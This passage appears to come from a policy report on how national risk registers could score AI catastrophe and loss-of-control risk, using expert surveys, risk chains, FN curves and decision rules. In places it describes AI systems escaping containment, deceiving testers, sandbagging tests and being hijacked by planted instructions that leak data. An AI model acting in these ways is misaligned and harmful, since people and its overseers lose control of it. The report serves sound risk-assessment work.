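The first row uses the 54% of panel members who chose "catastrophic". This is a share of people rather than a probability, but it is the nearest figure available and keeps the risk in band 4. The last row matches the invented distribution of AI escapes used earlier, in which 1% of incidents killed more than 1,000 people.

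Combining the median likelihood with the median severity can also mislead, because the experts who give the highest likelihoods may not be the ones who expect the worst harm. Suppose five experts put the chance of harm at 2%, 3%, 15%, 30% and 40%. The first three expect a catastrophe, while the other two are thinking of smaller escapes and expect moderate harm. The median likelihood is 15% and the median severity is catastrophic, as in the real survey. But the five experts' estimates for a catastrophe are 2%, 3%, 15%, zero and zero, and the median of those is 2%, which falls in band 3.

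The claim about consequences is weaker still. A UK government policy paper on pandemic preparedness puts the death toll in the 2025 register's pandemic scenario at 840,000, while the Australian panel's top category begins at just over 1,000 deaths. A loss of control could be as deadly as a pandemic or far deadlier, but the panel had no way to say so. Its answers support a top impact score and a likelihood score of 3 or 4, but don't show that the two dangers are of similar size.

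### The MIT and Queensland study

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), avoided the mismatch by asking directly about catastrophe. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

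The study divided AI risk into 24 categories, and participants rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each category, they split 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as the global collapse of democracy.

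The experts made their estimates twice, first assuming that organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Without new measures, the average estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
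| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Misalignment is the closest of these to loss of control. Every figure in the table falls in the British 5–25% band. With pragmatic measures in place, all 24 risks still had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5%, so each would score at least 4 for likelihood.

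The impact score is harder to work out, because British officials mainly count harm inside the UK. If a million deaths were spread around the world in proportion to population, about 8,400 would be in Britain, well inside the top band. But Britain's share of a $100 billion loss, in proportion to the size of its economy, would be roughly $3 billion, which is only band 4. The two thresholds, a million deaths and $100 billion, would match only if a life were worth $100,000, far less than rich governments assume when they decide how much to spend on safety. Someone who expects AI to cause expensive fraud could have put points in the same catastrophic category as someone who expects it to kill millions.

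Several of the 24 risks would not qualify for the British register. Inequality, environmental harm and power centralisation build up gradually, so officials would treat them as chronic. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, causes accidents but is not itself an accident. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks could each produce a sudden emergency, though these categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could count as both a weapons risk and a dangerous capability.

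For the same reason, nobody should combine the probabilities as if the risks were separate. Eighteen independent risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this, since they didn't ask about the combined chance and the outcomes are probably correlated.

### What the placement says about the register

If these estimates are roughly right, an AI catastrophe is not a low-probability risk by the standards of a national register. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), an English emergency planning partnership, labels the 5–25% band "high". A risk with that likelihood and a top impact score would be near the top of the British matrix, beside a pandemic and the loss of drinking water.

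An official who accepted the estimates could not leave AI catastrophe off the matrix for being too unlikely. The reason would have to come from an earlier step, such as the decision to class AI as a chronic risk. An official who rejected the estimates might exclude the scenario as implausible, much as the White House tells its officials to avoid speculative ones. Either way, the risk has not received a low score, because nobody has put it on the matrix.

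### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of harm

Many of the best-known AI forecasts from 2026 give dates for progress rather than probabilities of disaster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give one of the earliest dates. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

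Their forecasts have moved quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The large change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

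Some forecasters expect a slower pace. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), a researcher puts the probability of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. That is almost double the previous estimate, and the researcher calls these guesses unstable.

To turn an arrival date into a risk score, an assessor also needs the chance that the AI leads to a catastrophe. Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 90% chance of arriving within five years and, if it arrives, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. The combined probability is 0.9%, which falls in band 2. Another person gives a 20% chance of arrival and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. The combined probability is then 6%, which falls in band 4, although the second person has the longer timeline.

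Direct estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier forecasting tournaments that gave a 0.01–0.35% chance by 2030, which falls in band 1 or 2. Those tournaments used a much higher threshold than the Delphi study, about 800 million deaths, so their figures do not directly contradict its results. Even the lowest figure doesn't imply a small risk, because it would mean about 670 expected deaths in Britain if the deaths were spread in proportion to population. That is 11 times as many as in the earlier example of a dam collapse.

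Some people in the field give much higher figures. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judges current models low-risk. A 10% risk spread evenly over the decade is a little over 5% in five years, just inside band 4. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% has no date, so an assessor couldn't place it on the matrix.

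*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, has warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. It also notes that there are many sceptics. "Possible" could mean anything from 1% to 50%, so this warning is no easier to score.

### Objections to the panels

People who agree to spend hours assessing AI risks probably worry about them more than those who decline. The Delphi team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. If the invited experts who completed the survey averaged 17% for misalignment and the rest would have averaged 1%, the average for all those invited would be about 4%, in band 3. Participants also rated only risks in their own specialisms, where they may be especially concerned.

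A similar doubt applies to the Australian panel, because Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act. The two studies are also not fully independent. Alexander Saeri contributed to the stress test, and its lead author, Greg Sadler, is one of the Delphi paper's many co-authors.

*AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of US national security practitioners, offers a partial check. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran it between April and July 2026. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level at which they would still support pushing for American leadership in AI. This suggests that concern extends beyond AI safety researchers. But each respondent chose their own threshold, so someone who would tolerate 1% and expects 2% counts the same as someone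 who would tolerate 20% and expects 50%.

The definitions are also vague. In the stress test, a loss of control could begin when a model bypasses containment, which AI agents did in the summer of 2026. Such an incident would count as moderate harm if the clean-up cost A$20 million. Yet the typical panel member expected a catastrophe, presumably because they imagined a system nobody could stop. The Delphi study's categories are broader still, and its participants may have imagined different policies when they read "pragmatic" measures.

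The experts also have no record of AI catastrophes against which to check their judgement, so nobody has been right or wrong often enough to show skill at predicting them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions) do.

The form of the question may also have raised the estimates. People asked to divide 100 points among five categories tend to put some in each. That could help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2030, even though they included exposure to toxic content and unequal performance across groups. A 5% chance seems implausibly high for a chatbot's offensive output.

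Finally, an average can hide strong disagreement. If nine experts give 2% and one gives 90%, the average is 10.8%, although nine of the ten would put the risk in band 3. The Delphi participants disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The published confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed.

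### Registers already use weak numbers

These objections are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but national registers already contain figures that officials have little reason to trust. The Swiss estimate for a severe solar storm fell by a factor of 21 between two editions, from 1 in 80 a year to 1 in 1,700. Boyd and Wilson explain that the assessors relied on a mathematical analysis in which the intensity of solar storms declines with time after an event. Later evidence from radiocarbon in tree rings suggests that large storms may be much more common than scientists had thought, so the estimate may have to rise again. The Swiss assessors still kept solar storms in their assessment, and British officials published their very uncertain entry for a widespread digital failure.

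The comparison has limits because researchers can check a solar storm estimate against tree rings, whereas a new AI panel would mostly collect more opinions. Also, the Swiss figure could be too high or too low, but self-selection probably raises the AI estimates. Officials could correct for this by lowering the estimates. The next table shows how large the correction would have to be to change the score.

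| Estimate of catastrophe within five years | As given | Divided by 10 | Divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, no new measures | 21.5% (band 4) | 2.2% (band 3) | 0.2% (band 2) |
| Misalignment, no new measures | 17% (band 4) | 1.7% (band 3) | 0.17% (band 1) |
| Misalignment, pragmatic measures | 9% (band 4) | 0.9% (band 2) | 0.09% (band 1) |

Dividing the estimates by ten would move these risks out of the pandemic's cell but leave them in likelihood band 2 or 3, alongside many ordinary register entries. Even officials who think the panels' estimates are 100 times too high could enter an AI catastrophe with a likelihood score of 1 or 2, a top impact score and a note that their confidence is low.

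## Methods that estimate the probability of AI catastrophe

An official who wants to include AI catastrophe in a risk register but distrusts a single figure from an expert panel can use methods other than the risk matrix. These methods keep the probabilities and either use them directly or build them up from smaller estimates that people can check.

### Ranking by expected loss

The simplest method ranks risks by expected loss and shows a range for each. The next table does this for three invented risks over five years, including the dam collapse and the AI catastrophe from the earlier matrix example.

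| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths, best guess | Expected deaths, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 12% (5–25%) | 500,000 (200,000–900,000) | 60,000 | 10,000–225,000 |
| AI catastrophe | 0.1% (0.001–10%) | 10 million (1–50 million) | 10,000 | 10–5 million |
| Dam collapse | 3% (2–4%) | 2,000 (1,000–3,000) | 60 | 20–120 |

The AI catastrophe ranks second by best-guess expected loss, far above the dam collapse that outranked it on the matrix. But its true expected loss could be smaller than the dam's, or more than 20 times the highest estimate for the pandemic. Willis and colleagues objected that rankings like this hide how weak the evidence on AI is, but showing the range largely answers that objection.

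The range of estimates can also change how the risks rank. If ministers give each risk's best guess an 80% chance of being right and its low and high estimates 10% each, the average is about 71,500 expected deaths for the pandemic and 508,000 for the AI catastrophe, which moves to first place. Almost all of the AI average comes from the high estimate, so a ranking by best guesses leaves out most of the expected harm from AI.

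This also makes the list easy to distort, since anyone who proposes a bad enough outcome can push a risk to the top. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, points out that with even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Two risks with infinite expected losses can't be ranked against each other. Officials could avoid the problem by counting only people alive today. A one-in-a-billion chance that everyone in Britain dies is then 0.07 expected deaths, so the size of a small probability affects the ranking again. However, the ranking would ignore the loss of future generations.

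*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIR, a method some companies already use to rank cyber risks by financial loss. Analysts give a range for each factor, such as how often attacks happen and what they cost. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges (Monte Carlo simulation), and the analysts report the expected loss per year. They often assume that extreme losses are very rare and that the factors are independent, and both assumptions can lead them to underestimate the worst losses.

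### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of a reactor accident. They divide the plant into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. A fault tree runs backwards from the accident to its possible causes, and an event tree runs forwards from one failure to its possible outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both.

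Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, rework the method for general-purpose AI. Assessors first look for hazards, using a checklist of what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. For example, they might ask what harm an AI agent could do if its planning improved greatly but its access to other systems did not. They consider harm from incompetence, such as misreading an instruction, and from competence, when a system does something harmful very well. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence, which is harder to test for.

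The assessors then write out the pathway from each hazard to harm. In one example from the paper, someone hides instructions in a document and plants it among the material an AI system consults. The system later retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. Assessors also work backwards from harms, such as a failure of the power grid, to find pathways they have missed.

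Assessors give each pathway a severity level and a likelihood level. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalent thresholds for money, jobs and the environment. Each likelihood band spans a factor of ten, and the bands run from more than 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100 million, with a separate level for the practically impossible. Assessors also record their assumptions, how good their evidence is and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong, so a reviewer can dispute one step without rejecting the whole assessment.

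The method still uses a matrix. A spreadsheet looks up each pair of levels in it and returns a score from 0 to 9. The dam collapse scores 6, and the AI catastrophe scores 6 or 7 because its 0.1% chance lies exactly on the border between two bands. This improves on the British grid, but the scores still hide most of the difference in expected deaths.

To avoid underestimating risk, Wisakanto and colleagues take the highest score among similar scenarios and the highest estimate that remains after team members compare their reasoning. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious risk, but the result depends on team size, since a team of ten will usually include a more pessimistic member than a team of two. The method also doesn't add risks together, so a catastrophe that could happen in 20 separate ways would get only the highest score among them.

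Probabilistic risk assessment in the nuclear and aerospace industries relies on parts with known failure rates. Nobody can divide a neural network into such parts, and the system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, so they use broad bands where a nuclear engineer would calculate a figure. They also trace how harm spreads through society, and prefer a rough look at many dangers to a precise study of a few.

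There is little evidence yet of how well PRA for AI's workbook works. The team released an early version in November 2024, according to *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* on the project's website. Specialists in high-risk industries reviewed the method, and the 2025 paper describes initial user testing. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a workbook assessment of a real AI system. The team also warns in *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* that a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise and may soon be out of date.

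### Joining scenarios to estimates

Touzet and colleagues call the wider approach risk modelling. They define it as writing a step-by-step causal scenario from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each step, two tasks that AI researchers usually do separately. A minister can't use a scenario to choose between two safeguards unless it includes estimates, and researchers who make estimates without a scenario tend to cover whatever is easiest to measure.

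AI risk assessments have mostly measured what models can do, which capability thresholds also rely on. Ziosi and colleagues warn that test results alone are not a measure of risk, and they find little guidance on how to use them in a risk model. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to the risk calculation and say the output should be a probability of harm.

One suggestion is to draw some scenarios as a "bow-tie" diagram, with the critical event in the middle. For loss of control, the left side shows causes, such as an AI system that deceives its testers, and barriers that might stop them, such as limits on computing power. The right side shows consequences, such as the system acquiring more resources, and barriers that might contain them, such as an international shutdown plan. A register entry usually lists causes and controls too, but the diagram makes it obvious when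 a cause has no barrier.

Researchers have made the most progress in estimating the risk from cyber attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a set of risk models by Barrett and colleagues, who split attacks into steps from a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. They then used an AI model's test scores to estimate how it would change the chance of success at each step, the number of attackers, how often they attack and the damage they do. In these risk models, AI increased the risk across the types of attack, in some by giving attackers new abilities and in others by letting them attack more often or bringing in less skilled people. For loss of control, there is no similar catalogue and no record of past cases from which to take a starting rate.

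### One chain, worked through

Suppose assessors want to estimate the chance that an escaped AI system causes mass deaths within five years. They split the scenario into four steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a system able to survive outside its control | 20% | 40% | 80% |
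| The system tries to escape | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Containment fails | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| People can't stop the system before it causes mass deaths | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| All four | 0.0004% | 0.08% | 16% |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above. The low and high estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of 25, but the product ranges from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 6. On the British scale, the best guess is in band 1 and the high estimate is in band 4.

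Those extremes are unlikely, because the assessors would have to be wrong in the same direction four times. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure and the errors are unrelated, a Monte Carlo simulation would give a 90% range of roughly 0.005% to 1.3%. The average would be about 0.3%, nearly four times the best guess, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. Using the average instead of the best guess would be enough to move the risk from band 1 to band 2.

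The errors may well be related, though. An assessor who overrates AI at the second step probably also overrates it at the fourth. If so, the true uncertainty is closer to the range in the table.

A second kind of dependence can make the calculation wrong, not just uncertain. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the assessors took the 20% for containment and the 10% for the last step from tests on weaker systems. A system able to survive on its own would probably also be better at breaking out and avoiding shutdown. If the correct figures for such a system were 60% and 50%, the best guess would rise from 0.08% to 1.2%, which is 15 times as high. Dependence can also reduce a risk, for example if developers contain their strongest systems most carefully.

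Jackson and colleagues find that most current models assume that their factors are independent, and that few model builders justify this assumption. A model with 5 factors has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 factors has 45. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it, can represent these links. But an event with 10 yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and no expert could sensibly estimate that many. A standard network also can't include a loop, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

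The chain covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out others, such as people handing over control voluntarily. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. A lower bound is good enough for comparing safeguards, but it is dangerous to rely on it when declaring a system safe.

### Plotting frequency against deaths

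A single probability also leaves out how bad the disaster might be. Safety regulators often use a curve that shows, for each number of deaths, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. One curve can include both the contained AI escape and the national catastrophe, which were in different cells of the matrix. Regulators can draw a limit on the same chart and check whether the curve rises above it at any point.

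In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people was more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills a million people, 20,000 times as many, must be no more likely than 1 in 100 million a year. The regulator set no limit for disasters of that size, so this figure is only illustrative.

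The next table applies the same line to the invented distribution of AI escapes used earlier, assuming a 6% chance of an escape each year.

| Deaths | Yearly chance of at least this many | Extended limit | Times over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 1 in 1,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 1 in 100,000 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 0.06% | 1 in 10 million | 6,000 |
| 10 million | 0.006% | 1 in 1 billion | 60,000 |

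On the British matrix, larger disasters have lower likelihood scores. As disasters get larger, their frequency falls more slowly than the number of deaths rises, so the largest disaster is the least acceptable against this limit.

Most of the Delphi estimates of the chance of catastrophe within five years without new measures were 10% or higher. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, which is two million times the extended limit for a million deaths. Even if the experts overestimated the risk a hundredfold, it would still be 20,000 times the limit.

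It is disputable whether the limit should apply to AI at all. The regulator wrote it for a single industrial site and cautioned that it might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam. A limit for one site also can't simply be applied to a worldwide technology that might save many lives. Britain's own pandemic scenario would also exceed the limit by a similar margin. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because a government can refuse an AI developer permission to operate but has no such control over a pandemic.

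The slope of the line is also a choice. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites lower the permitted frequency by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths, on the view that one large disaster is worse than many small ones. If the line continued from the British point with that slope, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 2 trillion a year, and nobody could ever demonstrate that a risk was that low.

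The same risk can look tolerable when measured per person. A 2% yearly chance of a million deaths, spread over eight billion people, gives each person a 1 in 400,000 chance of dying from it in a year, well below the British regulator's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Whether the risk is tolerable therefore depends on whether a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate ones. They clearly are for a government that has to keep hospitals, food supplies and public order going.

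### Who would set a limit for AI?

According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable in the nuclear, food, medicines and aviation industries, and companies must prove that they meet the standard. American reactor operators must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, and the chance of a large release of radiation below 1 in a million. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter. British nuclear inspectors rely less on fixed numbers and ask operators to reduce risk until further measures would cost far more than the added safety justifies.

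Behrens and Özcan found the reverse in AI in late 2024, when companies were choosing both the limits and the tests. Governments have since passed more laws, but these still leave much of the choice to developers. California's SB 53 covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and requires the largest developers to publish how they assess them. The British regulator also uses a figure of 50 deaths, but the Californian definition sets no maximum probability for such an event.

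Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement closer to the nuclear one. Developers would estimate the probability and size of the harm, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with preset limits before allowing a system to be deployed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. In a more cautious 2024 proposal, Koessler, Schuett and a colleague suggested that companies use risk limits to help choose their capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on those thresholds because the risk estimates are not yet reliable enough.

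The cautious version seems right for now. A developer whose launch depends on one number has a strong incentive to get that number just under the limit, and the chain above shows how easily it could do so by changing a few assumptions. Anthropic's near miss with its own research threshold depended on similar assumptions, although they concerned something much easier to measure than catastrophe.

Regulators would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each AI model or to the whole industry. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each allows about one case of core damage a century. A limit for each AI model would similarly allow the total risk to grow with every release. For a catastrophe that could affect everyone, it makes more sense to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, although they would very likely disagree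 about their shares.

### Estimates without a track record

None of these methods can be tested against a record of past events, which is what makes flood estimates trustworthy. Jackson and colleagues point out that the purpose of a model of AI catastrophe is to help prevent the events that would test it.

AI systems and attackers also adapt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of someone who sends a hundred fraudulent emails without success and uses those failures to write a better one. An analyst who treated every attempt as equally likely to fail would underestimate the chance of eventual success. An AI system could also make the evidence misleading by deliberately doing badly in tests. No calculation includes a pathway that nobody has thought of. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them.

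The usual reply is that officials have to decide anyway, and that an explicit estimate is easier to correct than an unstated one. The history of the Reactor Safety Study partly supports this. Before it began, one technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* recounts that critics attacked the results and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected them in 1979. But because the study had stated its assumptions, reviewers could argue about particular data and modelling choices. The Three Mile Island accident that year involved the sort of combined equipment failure and human error that the older methods had struggled to predict. The industry then used the probabilistic approach much more widely.

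AI estimates are somewhat less well supported than reactor estimates, which draw on decades of data on pumps, valves and operators. Still, there is evidence about some steps in an AI chain. The escapes of summer 2026 are direct evidence about whether systems break out of containment, though not about whether people could stop a much more capable one. If new tests raised the estimated chance of failed containment from 20% to 60%, the result of the chain would triple and everyone could see why. A matrix score would be harder to correct because the reasons behind it are usually missing.

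An estimate can also be useful before anyone agrees on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different figures for the yearly damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. In the four-step chain, halving any one probability halves the risk, whether it starts at 0.08% or 16%. Officials can therefore compare the cost of halving each probability without first agreeing on the total.

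## Methods that do not depend on a probability

Some critics think no estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is good enough to guide policy. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is too unlike past events for anyone to estimate its probability from them, and that no theory exists from which to deduce it. Officials who accept this argument still have to decide whether to prepare, and decision theorists have developed rules for choosing under deep uncertainty.

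### Minimax regret

Regret here means how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one would have. Minimax regret, which the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose preparing for an AI catastrophe costs £1 billion and would cut the damage from £100 billion to £60 billion. The largest possible regret is £1 billion for preparing, if no catastrophe happens, and £39 billion for not preparing, if one does. Minimax regret therefore favours preparing, without needing a probability for the catastrophe.

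| Choice | If the catastrophe happens | If it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Lose £61bn, regret 0 | Lose £1bn, regret £1bn | £1bn |
| Don't prepare | Lose £100bn, regret £39bn | Lose nothing, regret 0 | £39bn |

Minimax regret favours preparing, without requiring anyone to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. Under expected loss, spending £1 billion on the preparations is worthwhile only if they save more than that on average, which requires the chance of catastrophe to be above 2.5%. A minister who put the chance at 0.1% and one who put it at 20% would therefore disagree under expected loss, but both would prepare under minimax regret.

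The rule can also lead to overspending. Suppose officials add a plan that costs £30 billion and prevents all the damage. Its largest regret is £30 billion, if there is no catastrophe. In a catastrophe, the cheap plan would lose £61 billion and the expensive one £30 billion, so the cheap plan's largest regret is now £31 billion. Minimax regret therefore selects the expensive plan, even though that plan has the lower expected loss only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 48%. A minister who is confident that the chance is below 1% would be right to reject it.

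### Plans that do tolerably in many futures

Robust decision-making, which RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, is a method for finding a plan that performs acceptably in many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in most of them. Analysts test each plan in each of these futures, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again.

*Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, sorts expectations about AI into three views that could serve as futures for such a test. AI could be overhyped, a powerful but manageable "normal" technology, or the start of autonomous systems that people may not be able to control. The next table shows invented losses, in billions of pounds, for three ways of running a national electricity grid.

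| Plan | AI disappoints | Normal technology | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate fully | 5 | 0 | 150 |
| Use no AI | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Use AI, but keep manual controls | 3 | 2 | 9 |

If ministers can tolerate a loss of up to £10 billion, only the plan with manual controls is acceptable in every future. Analysts would then ask what could make that plan fail. It might fail, for example, if no engineer had practised with the manual controls for years.

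Without the column for autonomous AI, full automation would also be acceptable. Leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so the method reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it. Water managers on the Colorado River have used robust decision-making with models of rainfall and demand that generate thousands of futures. For AI, people have to invent the futures, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events in advance.

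Canada tried a simpler version in March 2025, when its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop for about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios for 2030 that participants considered, from a stall in progress to one or more superintelligent systems that nobody can control. The suggested responses conflict. If AI stalls, governments should promote its adoption, whereas preventing an uncontrollable system requires international agreement not to build one.

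Plans that suit every future, such as better cyber defences, tend to be modest. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 forum in the US Capitol where about 80 participants looked for "no-regrets" actions, which improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions about AI. These actions are a sensible place to start, but a measure that would be wasted if AI stalls, such as a costly treaty on superintelligence, could fail the no-regrets test and still matter most in the worst case.

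### Precaution and its cost

Precautionary rules allow or require action against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require a developer to prove that a technology is safe before using it.

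Critics object that such rules could justify spending on any disaster somebody can imagine. Minimax regret has the same weakness, and its results also depend on how an official groups the disasters. An official who applied it separately to 200 imagined disasters, each with the costs in the first example, would spend £200 billion on preparations, twice the damage any one of them could do. If the official applied it once to the whole list, and at most one disaster could happen, the official would prepare for none, because wasting £200 billion is a larger regret than the £39 billion from being unprepared for one disaster.

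Precautionary rules can also leave out the benefits that people give up. If a new medical AI would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, delaying it for two years would result in 10,000 preventable deaths. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent because it forbids the delay as well as the technology. Officials have to weigh the harm from delay against the option value of waiting, as in the earlier example of an AI system for the electricity grid.

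A narrower rule avoids much of this. It would apply only to catastrophic or irreversible harm, require some evidence of how the harm could happen, and count the cost of the precautions. Loss of control over AI would qualify for cheap precautions under this rule, because AI agents have already broken out of test environments. Whether the rule would justify stopping AI development is much harder to say and depends on how much weight officials give to thin evidence.

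### Measuring evidence and ignorance separately

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests describing thin evidence with two numbers. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence in favour of an outcome, and "plausibility" is whatever the evidence doesn't refute. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your belief in rolling a star is one in six, because the evidence supports a star on only one side. The plausibility is four in six, because the evidence rules out only the two blank sides. Someone who had to name a single probability might say one in three, based on the visible sides, and the listener wouldn't learn that half the die was hidden.

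For AI, Lohn expects ignorance to be much larger than randomness for some time. Two experts could both say 25% and mean very different things. One might have strong evidence on every part of the question, with belief and plausibility both at 25%. The other might know almost nothing, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

The difference also affects what happens when officials combine opinions. Lohn takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe.

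| What the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80% | How the analyst treats their disagreement | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We don't know" | There is none | 32% | 100% |
| "We're sure it won't happen" | As ignorance | 3% | 32% |
| "We're sure it won't happen" | Removes it and rescales the rest | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Lohn acknowledges that having several methods that give such different results is an important shortcoming, and that the inputs are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. Plausibility is a poor reason to spend money, because an imagined disaster with no evidence for or against it has a plausibility of 100%. Belief is a better filter because it requires supporting evidence.

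The practical proposal is for policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. A register could record both answers next to the likelihood score. British officials already record their confidence in each score, but a minister can't tell from a low confidence rating whether the experts have conflicting evidence or hardly any.

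### Exercises and stress tests

In a stress test, the testers assume that a disaster has happened and examine whether an organisation could cope. The scenario has to be plausible, but nobody needs to agree on its probability.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises on loss of control that RAND held in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world.

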